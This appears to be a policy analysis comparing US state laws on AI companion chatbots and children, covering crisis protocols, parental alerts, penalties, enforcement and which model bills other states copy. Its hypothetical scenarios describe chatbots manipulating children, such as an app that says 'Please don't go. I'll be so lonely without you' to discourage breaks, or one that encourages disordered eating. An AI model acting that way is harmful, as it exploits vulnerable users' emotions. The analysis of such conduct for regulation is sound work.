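Oregon's law includes the most thoughtful crisis response. Besides the referral to 988 or a youth line, the Oregon Legislative Assembly's text requires operators to use "clinical best practices and expertise" in deciding how the chatbot intervenes if someone keeps expressing suicidal thoughts. An operator could decide that this means contacting a parent, but doesn't have to. The youth line reflects who supported the law. Lines for Life, which runs a service where teenagers talk to trained peers, describes its campaign for the bill in *Governor Highlights Oregon Law Requiring AI Companion Apps to Connect Teens*. Oregon requires no parental controls.

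The Georgia General Assembly's text requires "escalation procedures for repeated or severe crisis indicators" but doesn't define escalation, which could mean a message to a parent, a review by staff or a call to emergency services. For accounts that an operator knows belong to children, it must offer tools for managing screen time, privacy, notifications, safety settings and any simulated relationship. The Georgia Senate's announcement calls these "parental control tools". The statute defines "parental controls" but never uses the term after that. It requires an operator to offer the tools "to a minor or parent", so a company that gave them only to the child would seem to comply.

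Before Georgia's governor signed the bill, CCIA (2026) asked him to veto it, pointing out that its members already offered parental tools. That is a reasonable argument about large companies, but a weaker one about small companion apps, which have less to lose from a bad reputation among parents.

New Jersey's Kids Code might apply to a chatbot inside a social network. The Future of Privacy Forum's *A New Design Code Takes Root in the Garden State* explains that either the child or a parent can adjust the code's protective settings, whereas in California only a parent can. Notifications are off by default, and the code bars them during school hours as well as overnight. It also requires a way for children and parents to report harm, but the analysis describes no crisis protocol.

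| State | Response to a child's suicide threat | Must a parent hear of the threat? | Who can change the child's settings? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Crisis referral; if the threat is credible and imminent, notice to a linked parent or direct access to a crisis line | No, but a parent must hear after a death or serious self-harm, if practicable | Only a parent |
| New York | Crisis referral, for relationship-simulating chatbots | No | Nobody can lift the ban for a child |
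| Oregon | Referral to 988 or a youth line, then further intervention | No | No controls required |
| Georgia | Crisis referral and undefined escalation | No | The child or a parent |
| New Jersey | None specific to chatbots | No | The child or a parent, on covered services only |

### One night in five states

Suppose that one night in October 2027, a 15-year-old girl tells a companion app that she plans to kill herself before morning. The operator knows her age, and she has linked her account to her mother's. All the laws in the table are in force.

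In California, the app must refer the girl to a crisis service. If the operator judges the threat credible and imminent, it can alert her mother, show the girl a call button, or both. An alert might fail because the statute doesn't specify how to send it, and an email sent at midnight could go unread until morning. The girl may also be close to her two-hour limit. The statute makes no exception for a child in crisis, so an app that applied the limit automatically could cut her off mid-conversation. A sensible company would keep the crisis screen open and argue that using it no longer counts as chatting.

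In New York, the app must detect her statement and refer her to a crisis line. It can't encourage her to keep the plan secret or avoid getting help from adults. The app alerts her mother only if the company has chosen to offer that feature.

Oregon requires the app to give the girl a link to 988 or to a youth line where she might talk to someone her own age. If she says she doesn't want to talk to anyone and still intends to carry out her plan, the app must follow the further steps its operator developed from clinical practice. In Georgia, her plan should count as a severe indicator and trigger whatever escalation procedure the operator has. Neither state requires the operator to use the linked account.

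In New Jersey, the Kids Code doesn't apply to the app, so the code doesn't require a referral, alert or call button. The company might still show her a crisis number, because it wants to help or fears a lawsuit, but she would be relying on the company's policy.

If she used ChatGPT instead, California's rule would still apply, but OpenAI could argue that Oregon's and Georgia's laws and New York's older law do not.

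### What parental alerts do now

OpenAI already offers the parental alerts it announced after the Raine lawsuit, though none of these states requires them. When the alerts launched in 2025, The Decoder reported that the system could also alert emergency services if necessary. In August 2026, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections for users aged 13 to 17, and said it was adding alerts about eating disorders while "limiting what is shared" with parents.

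According to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards*, parents who link accounts can set quiet hours and manage voice mode and image generation, but can't read the chats. The article lists no daily time limit among the controls, so California's two-hour default would be a real change to ChatGPT, especially because it would apply even if a parent did nothing.

A teenager can unlink their account from a parent's, but the parent then gets a message, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Changed How ChatGPT Works for Teens*. The warning is useful but doesn't tell the parent whether the child is suicidal or just annoyed. Under Adam's Law, unlinking would also lock the defaults again, so a teenager whose parent had allowed extra time would lose it.

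The alerts have performed badly in tests. *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, from Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute, compared ChatGPT before and after the August launch using more than 4,000 prompts. Testers explicitly discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent without triggering an alert. Alerts came only for accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive topics. ChatGPT also missed more than a quarter of the crisis referrals that testers thought it should have made.

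Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputed the findings and defended its account-linking process. Scripted chats on new accounts may differ from a real child's, and the tests don't show how often ChatGPT alerts parents when their children are safe. Still, hostility to OpenAI probably doesn't explain the results, because the institute gets some of its funding from companies whose products it tests, and Common Sense Media was OpenAI's partner on the ballot measure that led to Adam's Law.

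If the alerts depend on weeks of history, they may conflict with New York's ban on using mental health information from earlier sessions. OpenAI could argue that a background safety system isn't a feature of the companion, but a cautious company might switch off history-based alerts for children in New York, just as California starts to encourage them.

There doesn't seem to be a public figure for how many families have linked ChatGPT accounts. It is the most important missing number, because an alert can't reach a parent who hasn't linked accounts. Adam's Law requires companies to promote parental controls but not to publish how many families use them.

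### How many alerts would be false?

Suicidal planning is rare in any one week, so even an accurate detector can produce many false alarms. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning, according to ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*. If the same rate held for children, a million linked accounts would include about 1,500 such children each week. The table shows how three hypothetical detectors would perform at that rate.

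| Detector | Correct alerts | False alarms | Children missed | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%; wrongly flags 1 in 100 other children | 1,350 | 9,985 | 150 | 12% |
| Catches 90%; wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 | 1,350 | about 1,000 | 150 | 57% |
| Catches 50%; wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 | 750 | about 100 | 750 | 88% |

A company that wants few false alarms will probably miss more children, which might be why ChatGPT sends so few alerts. California's standard is stricter than the one OpenAI used for its figure. Fewer children pose a "credible and imminent" threat than show signs of planning, so the share of correct alerts could be lower than in the table.

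Failing to warn a parent about a child in danger is usually much worse than frightening a parent whose child is safe. But false alarms also do harm. One might reveal that a boy has been asking about depression or his sexuality, and after two mistaken alerts his parents may ignore a third.

### Should the law require notice?

The best argument for mandatory notice is that a parent can do things a crisis line can't, such as sit with the child, lock up the medicine and drive her to a hospital. A call button helps only if the child presses it, and a child who has decided to die may not. Given what the Raines allege, it is odd that the law named after their son lets a company choose not to tell the family. Making notice optional may also mislead parents, who will assume that linking accounts means they will hear about an emergency.

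Opponents can answer that some homes are dangerous and that children will stop confiding. Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026) found that 12% of American teenagers had used chatbots for emotional support or advice. Some of them presumably chose a chatbot because it wouldn't tell their parents. If the chatbot might tell them, these teenagers could unlink the account, use a chatbot that doesn't know their age, or say nothing to anyone. The chatbot could then no longer refer them to a crisis line.

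Therapists who treat teenagers face the same problem. They commonly promise to keep what patients say private unless someone is in serious danger, and they explain that exception at the start. Their practice suggests that a narrow, well-explained exception need not destroy trust. But a teenager knows her therapist, who can use judgement about when and how to tell her parents, and she may trust a company's software less. It is unclear how many children would hide suicidal thoughts from a chatbot that could alert a parent.

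More than 300 mental health practitioners in New York endorsed that state's bill, according to The Tech Oversight Project (2026). The bill requires no notice to parents, but the practitioners were endorsing a ban on harmful features, which someone who favours parental alerts could also support. Professional support for the state laws therefore doesn't settle whether parents should be told.

On balance, operators should have to notify a parent who has linked an account when the threat is credible and imminent. California already excuses notice that would endanger the child, which answers the most serious objection, and its standard is high enough to keep most ordinary sadness private. A state copying the law could require both the alert and the call button, or only the button where an alert would be dangerous. It should also make the advance warning to children describe only the emergencies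 in which a parent will be told, and require operators to publish how many accounts are linked, how many alerts they send and how many prove false.

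## Who can enforce these laws, and for how much?

California's Adam's Law lets public prosecutors sue over any violation and harmed children sue over some. New York and Georgia leave enforcement to their attorneys general, while Oregon leaves it entirely to injured users. New Jersey's Kids Code allows both kinds of suit but doesn't cover stand-alone chatbots. Because of these differences, a careless mistake that reaches 2,000 children could bring a penalty of up to $10 million in California and none in Oregon or Georgia.

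### Prosecutors in California

Section 21816 of the chaptered text, posted on GovBuddy, lets a prosecutor seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and up to $15,000 for each intentional one. The Attorney General can seek these penalties, as can the other officials who enforce California's Unfair Competition Law, including district attorneys and the city attorneys of the largest cities. A local office keeps any penalty it wins, which can help fund later cases.

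A prosecutor doesn't have to prove that anyone was harmed, only that the violation "affected" children, a word the statute doesn't define. The word is easy to apply to a chatbot that flirts with 300 children, but harder to apply to a company that skips its child safety audit. The company could argue that the missed audit affected no child, while a prosecutor could argue that it affected every child who used the chatbot. If a million children used it, the prosecutor's reading would allow a maximum penalty of $5 billion. A judge can always set a lower figure, but a state copying the law would do better to set a fixed daily penalty for missed audits and risk assessments.

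The final text omits two harsher penalty provisions that were in the April draft analysed by the Senate Judiciary Committee. That draft added punitive damages, which punish a defendant beyond the harm it caused, and counted every missed notice that the chatbot is AI as a separate violation. According to the Assembly committee's July analysis, a business coalition called this "excessively punitive" because prosecutors could collect punitive damages without showing harm.

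### When a California family can sue

Adam's Law gives injured people the right to sue only for violations of the first five duties in section 21812(d).

| A harmed child can sue over | Only prosecutors can enforce |
|---|---|
| The crisis protocol, including its rule on alerts to parents | Age determination |
| Usage reminders and similar safeguards | Risk assessments and child safety policies |
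| Default settings and parental controls | Notice to parents and record-keeping after a death or serious self-harm |
| Notices that the chatbot is AI | Limits on the sale and use of children's data |
| The 14 conduct rules | Audits, interface tests and the channel for reporting incidents |

Families can't sue under the section that restricts advertising, but they can sue under one of the 14 conduct rules, which covers unlawful advertisements during a chat. A girl might therefore have a claim if her chatbot inserted a targeted advertisement for diet pills into the conversation and it harmed her.

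To have a claim, a child must have suffered "actual harm". Financial harm must exceed $1,000 per child, so a boy who spends $400 on gifts to keep his chatbot affectionate has no claim for the money. Emotional harm must amount to "serious emotional distress", which California courts generally understand as distress that a reasonable person couldn't cope with. A girl who feels foolish after a week of flattery wouldn't meet that standard. Physical harm has no threshold, so a child who injures herself after the chatbot encouraged it has a claim.

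A family that wins its case can recover its actual losses, legal fees and a court order against the company. The text no longer mentions punitive damages, though lawyers may try to seek them under a clause allowing "any other relief the court deems proper". The text also bars private suits under the Unfair Competition Law based on a violation of Adam's Law.

Adam's Law has no express provision for a child who dies. It allows a suit by the child or by a parent "acting on behalf of that child", so a dead child's own claim would have to pass to the child's estate under California's general rules. The parents would need an ordinary wrongful death suit to claim for their own loss. Adam's Law does not affect such suits, and the Raines sued OpenAI before the law existed.

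The limits also matter when an age check fails. If a company lets a 15-year-old into the adult version, her family can't sue over that failure. They could still sue over what the chatbot told her, because the law defines a child as anyone under 18, whatever the company believed. The company would answer that its precautions were reasonable because it had good grounds to think she was an adult. The family has no claim under Adam's Law against a company that bars children altogether, because the five duties don't apply to it.

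Families can't sue over a missing risk assessment or audit either, but its absence would help them show that a company broke a conduct rule by failing to take reasonable measures. The statute makes an audit report confidential once the Attorney General has it, but doesn't expressly stop a family from seeking the company's own copy in a lawsuit.

In one respect, families had stronger rights under SB 243. That law lets anyone injured by a violation claim at least $1,000 per violation, however small the loss. Adam's Law keeps this right but deletes three of the rules families could enforce with it, which protect users the company knows are children. If a chatbot produced a sexually explicit image for a child in 2026, the family could claim $1,000 by showing some injury. From July 2027, the family will have to prove serious distress or another qualifying harm. Families can still sue under SB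 243 if the company has no proper suicide and self-harm protocol.

### The other four states

| State | Who can sue | Maximum public penalty | What families can recover | Time to cure a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Prosecutors; harmed children, over some duties | $5,000 per affected child if negligent, $15,000 if intentional | Actual losses and legal fees | None |
| New York | Attorney general | $25,000 per violation | No claim under the law | None |
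| Oregon | Injured individuals | None | Actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater; possibly legal fees | None |
| Georgia | Attorney general | $10,000 per knowing violation, for each user and each day | No claim under the law | 30 days for some first violations, if the attorney general allows it |
| New Jersey (Kids Code) | Attorney general; children and their parents | $10,000 for a first offence, $20,000 for each later one | Triple losses or $5,000 per violation, whichever is greater; legal fees; sometimes punitive damages | None |

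The New York State Senate's text sets the $25,000 maximum "per violation" but doesn't define a violation. It forbids an operator to provide unsafe features "to a covered user", and the attorney general could cite the singular "user" as some support for counting each user separately. A company would reply that building one unsafe feature is a single violation.

The attorney general can also sue before a violation happens, recover damages and profits, and ask a court to order the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and "any algorithm trained in such data". A large AI company might fear that last remedy more than any fine, though it should not apply to models trained on other text. Suppose a company's chatbot used questions that New York bans to draw out children's feelings, and the company trained its next model on their answers. The attorney general could ask the court to order that model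 destroyed, although the company would argue that it had obtained the answers lawfully.

New York's law has two further provisions to stop companies from avoiding liability. If a corporate group arranged its structure to avoid paying, a court must make its affiliates share the liability. The law also voids contract terms that waive or burden its enforcement. This second provision would be more useful in California and Oregon, where companies can try to use their terms of service to keep families out of court, although federal arbitration law might limit its effect.

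Oregon, by contrast, relies on private lawsuits. Miller Nash's *Oregon's New AI Companion Law* notes that the statute includes no enforcement by the attorney general. An individual can sue after losing money or property or suffering some "other injury in fact", and the Oregon Legislative Assembly's text guarantees a successful plaintiff at least $1,000 per violation. Relying on lawsuits is a serious weakness when the victim is a child, because a 14-year-old who enjoys a chatbot's romantic attention is unlikely to call a lawyer, and the company doesn't have to tell her parents.

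PYMNTS's *Oregon Advances AI Chatbot Law With Private Liability Provision* says that Oregon's law doesn't define how to count violations. If a chatbot sends one teenager 300 unlawful messages, the minimum damages could be $1,000 or $300,000.

Georgia's maximum penalty grows fastest because the General Assembly's text counts each day as a separate violation for each affected user. An earlier draft allowed only $1,000 per violation and capped a company's fines at $500,000, but the enacted law has no cap. The penalty applies only to "knowing" violations. For careless ones, the attorney general can seek compensation, costs and a court order.

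That restriction limits the value of Georgia's cure period to companies. The attorney general may give a company 30 days to fix a first violation, but not one that involves knowing misconduct, sexual exploitation of a child or self-harm. A violation that qualifies for a cure couldn't have brought a fine anyway, so curing it only spares the company a lawsuit over compensation and costs.

New Jersey offers families the most generous remedies against the services its law covers. Mayer Brown explains that a court can award $5,000 per violation or triple damages for negligence, and punitive damages for reckless or knowing violations. A breach also violates the state's Consumer Fraud Act, which carries the fines listed in PolicyRisk's *A4015*. EPIC (2026) praised this "dual enforcement" by the attorney general and families.

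### One failure, 2,000 children

Suppose that in October 2027 a companion app company releases an update without testing it properly. For one day, whenever a child says goodbye, the chatbot answers, "Please don't go. I'll be so lonely without you." Two thousand children in each state receive the message once. The message discourages breaks and simulates loneliness, so it falls under the conduct rules of all four states that regulate chatbots directly.

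The table shows the most each state could collect and the most families could claim without proving the size of their losses. The figures in the "knowing" column apply if managers saw the problem that morning and left the update running.

| State | Penalty if careless | Penalty if knowing | Families' minimum awards, if all 2,000 won |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | $10 million | $30 million | None; actual losses only |
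| New York | $25,000 for one violation, or $50 million if each child counts | The same | No claim |
| Oregon | None | None | $2 million |
| Georgia | None | $20 million | No claim |
| New Jersey, stand-alone app | None | None | No claim |
| New Jersey, chatbot inside a covered social network | $10,000 for one offence, or almost $40 million if each child counts | The same | $10 million |

The last row depends on a New Jersey court treating the message as manipulative design. Real penalties would probably be much smaller everywhere, because judges can go below the maximum and companies usually settle.

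California's result is the easiest to predict because its statute requires the court to count children. New York's penalty could range from too small to worry a large company to the largest in the table, depending on how the law is interpreted. The attorney general could settle the interpretation by regulation, though a court might not accept it. Georgia's figure depends most on how quickly the company reacts. If managers left the update running for three days and it reached the same children each day, the maximum would rise to $60 million.

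Hardly any of the 2,000 families would recover money in California, because a single clingy message rarely causes serious emotional distress. Enforcement would therefore depend on a prosecutor. In Oregon, each family that could show an injury could ask for $1,000. Few would sue on their own, but a lawyer might combine their claims in a class action if the court permitted one.

### Do the laws need private suits?

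Supporters of private suits doubt that public officials can enforce these laws alone. ComplianceHub.Wiki, a website for compliance staff, argues that an attorney general's office with a fixed headcount picks "a handful of large, visible targets a year" and negotiates a penalty unrelated to the number of users affected. New York City's law on hiring software offers some support for this view, because city officials missed most of the potential violations that state auditors found. Children's groups in California shared the worry. Children Now complained that the ballot measure from OpenAI and Common Sense Media had placed "serious limitations on the ability to enforce the law".

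The staffing argument is weaker for ChatGPT than for small companion apps. Any attorney general looking for a chatbot case will think of OpenAI, and several states can share the work, as they are doing in a joint suit against the company. The hundredth most popular romance app is unlikely to attract that attention. It will probably also be exempt from audits in California until 2032, so a lawsuit over harm to a child may be the first time anyone examines it closely.

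Companies reply that private suits reward lawyers for finding technical faults. TechNet warned California's legislators of "duplicative, inconsistent, and abusive litigation". It said a company could face three legal actions over a single conversation: a family's suit under SB 243, another under the new law, and a public prosecution. No rule would have deducted one payment from another. The business coalition added that vague rules, such as the one against trying to "diagnose or treat" a child, expose companies to claims over ordinary, well-meant answers.

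These objections fit Oregon's law better than California's final text. Troutman Pepper Locke's *Oregon Legislature Passes Bill Regulating Consumer-Facing Interactive AI* (2026) highlights that Oregon's law combines ambiguous terms with statutory damages, which are fixed sums a court can award without proof of a larger loss. If a chatbot says a polite "I'll miss our chats!" to 5,000 Oregon children as they log off, it has arguably simulated loneliness, and a lawyer could demand $5 million. Many of those claims would fail because plaintiffs must prove an injury, but a company might settle rather than contest them in court.

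The same fixed sum gives companies a reason to be careful. Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*, suggests that statutory damages may create stronger incentives than Washington state's law, which allows private suits without them. Baker Botts' *Oregon SB 1546* describes the choice for businesses as "prevent or pay". The prospect of such suits did not lose the bill much support in Oregon, where it passed 26 to 1 in the Senate and 52 to 0 in the House.

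California removed most of what TechNet feared. Families with small losses have no reason to sue under Adam's Law, and those with severe losses could usually have sued for negligence or a defective product without it. The new right to sue still helps the second group, because they can point to a specific legal duty instead of arguing about what a careful company would have done. They can also recover their legal fees, which American courts rarely award in ordinary injury cases.

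In California, only prosecutors can act against small, widespread violations, such as a chatbot letting 100,000 children talk past the two-hour limit. Local prosecutors who keep the penalties they collect may well pursue some of these. A state with only one enforcer should be more cautious about copying California's thresholds. It could offer families a fixed sum for violations that are easy to recognise, such as a missing time limit or a chatbot that insists it is human, and require proof of serious harm for violations that are a matter of judgement, such as excessive flattery.

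## Which text are other states copying?

By early December 2026, no other state had enacted a copy of Adam's Law, and none of the leading pending bills appears to follow it. The most widespread text resembles Oregon's. Related bills became law in four other states during the year, and probably in a fifth. New Jersey is considering a very different bill that would make companies liable for injuries even if they had taken every reasonable precaution. This is weak evidence against the California model, because most legislatures had finished their 2026 sessions before Newsom signed the law on September 10.

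### How many bills and laws there are

In March, the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026) counted 98 chatbot bills in 34 states. By November 19, the Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) listed nearly 126 bills in 37 states. Both counts include bills on therapy chatbots, and in March only about half of the bills dealt specifically with companion chatbots. Democrats had introduced 53% of the bills and Republicans 46%.

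Far fewer bills have become law. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) lists twelve states with companion chatbot laws as of September 1: California, Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, New York, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington. Adam's Law and New York's October ban came later, but both states were already on the list. Gluck and Fryc (2026), who compile the Future of Privacy Forum's tracker, used a broader definition in August and listed 16 signed laws in 15 states, adding Maine, New Hampshire and Utah.

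In June, *Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) called the laws of 11 states "broadly similar". That is true of their main requirements. Tobey and colleagues, lawyers at DLA Piper, found that all twelve states make companies disclose that a chatbot is AI and respond to signs of suicidal thinking. Most also restrict sexual content and emotional manipulation when the user is a child. Tobey and colleagues do not list outside audits or risk assessments among the laws' common principles.

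### Four texts a legislature could copy

Three of the four main models are enacted laws. The fourth is the *People-First Chatbot Bill*, model legislation that the Consumer Federation of America, EPIC and the children's advocacy group Fairplay published in January. It protects users of all ages and treats chatbots as "products, not people" (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026).

| Model | Chatbots covered | Main method | How a company learns that a user is a child | Check on the company |
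|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam's Law (California) | Those capable of meeting a social need | Reasonable measures, time limits and parental controls | It determines everyone's age or protects everyone | Risk assessments; outside audits of the largest operators |
| SB 1546 (Oregon) | Those designed to simulate a relationship | Reasonable measures | It knows or has reason to believe it | No audit |
| Banned features (New York) | Almost any | A ban on twelve features | It must establish that a user is an adult before offering them | No audit |
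| People-First Chatbot Bill | Any that simulate conversation | Limits on the use of data; liability without fault | It knows or should know it, for some data rules | Its own monthly assessment |

California has already influenced other states' bills through its older law, SB 243. Future of Privacy Forum analysts identified three influential ways to define a companion chatbot. One follows SB 243 and depends on what the system is capable of. Another follows New York's 2025 law and depends on how the system behaves, for example whether it remembers a user and raises emotional subjects. The third, used in a bill before Congress, depends on whether a company designed or marketed the chatbot as a companion.

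A state can borrow California's definition without wanting its audits, so matching wording in the first section of a bill is weak evidence that the rest was copied. The time limits are better evidence, because in March the same analysts found no bill that required limits on session length. Adam's Law's one-hour default would therefore be easy to recognise in another state's bill.

### Google and the Oregon-type bills

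In March, the AI news publication Transformer reported on bills in Colorado, Hawaii, Arizona, Georgia, Nebraska and Idaho that closely resembled Oregon's. Its article *Six states, one playbook* identifies three kinds of change that would help companies.

Every bill except Georgia's exempted chatbots built into another service. A child might be protected when using an assistant in its own app, but would not be when using the same assistant inside a social network. This exemption could have benefited Google and Meta, which put chatbots in products that people already use.

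The bills also limited lawsuits. The most restrictive let only the attorney general enforce them, whereas Oregon relies on suits by injured users. Jai Jaisimha of the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, warned that attorneys general often lack the staff and money to enforce such laws.

The remaining change concerned knowledge of a user's age. Hawaii's bill required "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty" that the user was a child, and Arizona's protected only children with accounts. Arizona's special rules for children would therefore not have protected a 13-year-old using a free chatbot without logging in, even if she had mentioned her age. Jaisimha called such provisions a "technical loophole".

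Google supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, and its representative suggested changes to the text at a Hawaii hearing on March 18. Marjorie Connolly of The Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of large technology companies, accused the industry of giving legislators complete bills and using other groups to make it look as if the bills had local support. Google and the bills' sponsors did not answer Transformer's questions about the exemptions or Google's role.

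Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, replied that he had seen no model bill. He said Google worked with legislators on one provision at a time and was "consistent on what they want to see". He also had the opposite complaint about Hawaii's knowledge rule. He said there was "no way to verify a user is a minor without being privacy invasive" and argued that the rule could push companies to verify ages or collect too much information about people's behavior.

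The evidence shows that Google tried to influence some of these bills, but not that it wrote them. Similar exemptions in five states suggest coordination, but legislators also copy one another, and Google publicly supported only three of the six. Oregon's law may not be the original. When its legislature passed SB 1546 in March, Nebraska's bill had already been in committee for weeks and Georgia's had reached a Senate vote. The bills may all be based on an earlier draft that nobody has published.

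Sam Hiner of the Young People's Alliance objected that passing such bills would be "cementing the status quo" because legislators would think they had solved the problem. His organisation was promoting an alternative in Hawaii and has endorsed the People-First bill, so he was arguing for a competing text. His worry is still reasonable, because a legislature that has just passed a chatbot law has less reason to take up a stricter one the next year, although California did.

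### What became of the six bills

According to Gluck and Fryc, four of the six bills became law under their original numbers: Colorado's HB 1263, Georgia's SB 540, Hawaii's SB 3001 and Idaho's SB 1297. Arizona's governor vetoed HB 2311. Nebraska's LB 1185 seemed likely to die in committee, but the state enacted chatbot rules through another bill, LB 525. Gluck and Fryc's summaries of LB 525 and Idaho's law are almost identical, which suggests the Oregon-type text passed in Nebraska as part of LB 525.

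The bills changed as they moved through the legislatures. Georgia's House replaced the version that Transformer had examined. Colorado's law requires companies to estimate users' ages, which goes well beyond a trigger based on what a company already knows about them. Georgia added a much narrower age-estimation duty. According to Tobey and colleagues, a company there must use "commercially reasonable" methods to estimate age only where this is proportionate to the risk that a child will reach features that may generate sexually explicit content.

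Hawaii's law, unlike those of the other eleven states, has no exception for business chatbots or other narrow uses. So whatever Google requested in March, Hawaii's legislature did not simply pass what the industry wanted.

The enacted laws also differ in which chatbots they cover. Oregon and Georgia regulate systems designed to simulate a relationship, while Colorado, Idaho and Nebraska regulate any bot that "simulates human conversation and interaction". OpenAI could argue that Oregon's law doesn't cover ChatGPT, but it would have much more trouble arguing that in Idaho. The laws impose similar duties, but they don't share a single text that a company could apply in six states.

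Still, both parties have sponsored bills in this family, Republicans in Georgia and Arizona and Democrats in Colorado and Hawaii. One reason, according to MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026), is that the Trump administration, though hostile to state AI laws in general, asked Congress to leave state laws on child safety alone. A Republican legislator could therefore vote for chatbot rules without defying the president.

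### Connecticut and Washington went their own way

Connecticut's SB 5 takes effect on January 1, 2027. It defines an "AI companion" as any AI model that communicates in natural language and simulates human conversation, which covers ChatGPT as well as Replika. A company may not offer one to a child if it is "reasonably foreseeable" that the chatbot is capable of romantic, erotic or sexually explicit interaction. IBTimes UK's *Connecticut Lawmakers Pass Landmark Bill Banning AI Sex Chatbots for Minors* (2026) describes seven other grounds for barring a chatbot, including encouraging self-harm, offering unlicensed mental health services and putting validation ahead of factual accuracy.

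The word "capable" makes this test very hard to meet. Suppose a company's tests find that its chatbot flirts with simulated teenagers in one conversation out of 50,000. In California, the company could defend itself by showing that its precautions were reasonable, but in Connecticut its own test results would prove that it could foresee the behaviour. DLA Piper's lawyers warned that the law may in effect ban general-purpose chatbots for children, since developers can't reliably prevent every prohibited answer.

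Connecticut protects a company that "reasonably determined" that a user was at least 18, so companies have a strong reason to check ages even though the state, unlike California, does not expressly require it. The attorney general can seek penalties, and parents can sue within three years for their losses and for punitive damages. The House passed the bill by 131 votes to 17 and the Senate by 32 to 4.

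The test of foreseeable capability resembles the one in AB 1064, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2025 because he feared it would keep children away from chatbots altogether. Connecticut's definition is even wider. Its drafters probably borrowed the test from AB 1064, which would make the vetoed bill the California text with the most influence there.

Washington's HB 2225 is more moderate and also takes effect in 2027. The proposal that the governor's office and legislators presented in January included crisis referrals, limits on sexually explicit interaction with children and a ban on "manipulative engagement techniques" that prolong an emotional relationship, according to Axios' *Washington state considers sweeping new AI regulations* (2026). The enacted law requires companies to keep their chatbots from claiming to be human to any user, whereas several states protect only children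 from that claim. Companies must also remind children every hour that the chatbot isn't human, and adults every three hours.

Both legislatures finished their work months before Newsom signed SB 1119, so neither could have copied the final text. Having just settled their own rules, both states also have less need to adopt California's. To adopt Adam's Law, Connecticut would have to replace a stricter ban with a duty to take reasonable measures.

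### New Jersey's A5607

New Jersey's A5607, introduced on October 5, is the only prominent bill known to date from after the signing of Adam's Law. Giella traces it to the People-First model, and EPIC, which helped write that model, also says the bill is based on it. The bill's sponsors, Assembly members Cody Miller, Marisa Sweeney and Joe Danielsen, had almost four weeks to borrow from Adam's Law but chose the model, which had been public since January.

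A5607's most important rule concerns liability. If a chatbot persuaded a 15-year-old girl to stop eating for a week and she ended up in hospital, her family could win under Adam's Law only by showing that the company hadn't taken reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from encouraging disordered eating. Under A5607, the family would have to show that using the chatbot caused the injury, but the company's precautions would be no defence. The bill protects adults in the same way.

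New Jersey's A5607 would require a company to assess its chatbot for risks every month and reduce those risks under rules that the state's attorney general writes. California requires an assessment only before a company releases a new or substantially modified chatbot, so an app that stayed the same for three years would undergo 36 assessments in New Jersey and possibly none in California. But A5607 doesn't require an outside audit, and a company that assesses itself every month can easily end up copying the previous month's form. To prevent this, the model bill lets the attorney general choose the metrics and requires companies to publish information every month.

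The bill also wouldn't make companies determine users' ages, because most of its rules protect everyone. That avoids the face scans and identity checks that make California's law unpopular with privacy groups. It also means companies wouldn't have to give children a more limited product than adults, such as one with a daily time limit.

The People-First model does give parents one strong power. If a company knows or should know that a user is a child, it may not process that user's chats without a parent's consent. Each state can define a child as someone under 13 or under 18. The model's definition of processing includes using what the child types, so under a literal reading the chatbot couldn't even answer the child until a parent had agreed. The official statement that accompanies A5607 says only that companies may not process chats "under certain circumstances".

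Consent is different from notification, however. A mother might agree in January that her son can use a chatbot and hear nothing when he tells it in October that he wants to die. The model text has no equivalent of California's crisis protocol. A company that ignored the boy's statement would risk a lawsuit if he was hurt, which gives it a reason to build an alert but doesn't require it to send one.

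New Jersey's legislators have made at least one change to the model. Their bill, A5607, cuts the maximum time companies can keep chats from ten years to two, unless another law requires longer. The state could seek a $5,000 penalty for each violation. Users harmed by a breach of certain provisions could claim the greater of their losses or $5,000 per violation, plus legal fees.

The bill's first committee approved it on October 19, with some reluctance. *Assembly Committee Passes Chatbot User Protection Bill* (Pizarro, 2026) reports that one Republican voted against it and another abstained after comparing its supporters to cavemen who want to stamp out fire. Assemblywoman Carol Murphy, a Democrat, voted yes despite "certain reservations", and members were unsure how far the bill reached beyond the state. Beverly Brown Ruggia, speaking for the Consumer Federation of America and New Jersey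 Citizen Action, called it "the right approach". In mid-November, the bill was still in the Assembly's appropriations committee. New Jersey's current legislature sits until January 2028, so it has plenty of time to pass the bill or replace it with something closer to California's text.

### Bills from before the signing

New Jersey's two older chatbot bills are A4732, the disclosure bill, and A5090, the GAI Accountability Act. A5090 dates from May and would impose a penalty of $20,000 per violation. Neither bill can have copied the signed California law, though legislators could still amend them to borrow from it.

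Michigan's SB 760 has come closer to passing. The state Senate had approved it by August, and in mid-October parents and legislators were still pressing the House to act, as Dwyer (2026) reports in *Supporters push for Michigan bills to restrict 'addictive' social media feeds*. The bill is part of the Kids Over Clicks package, which also covers social media. Michigan's two-year session ends this month, and if the House doesn't vote by then, supporters will have to introduce the bill again.

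Like Adam's Law, SB 760 would require age assurance, according to the Future of Privacy Forum tracker, which defines this as verifying age before giving access to the chatbot. The bill would also restrict content for children, human-like or emotional behaviour, techniques that prolong use, and the use of data to train models. Both the attorney general and private individuals could enforce it. But the tracker lists no requirement for outside audits, risk assessments or parental tools.

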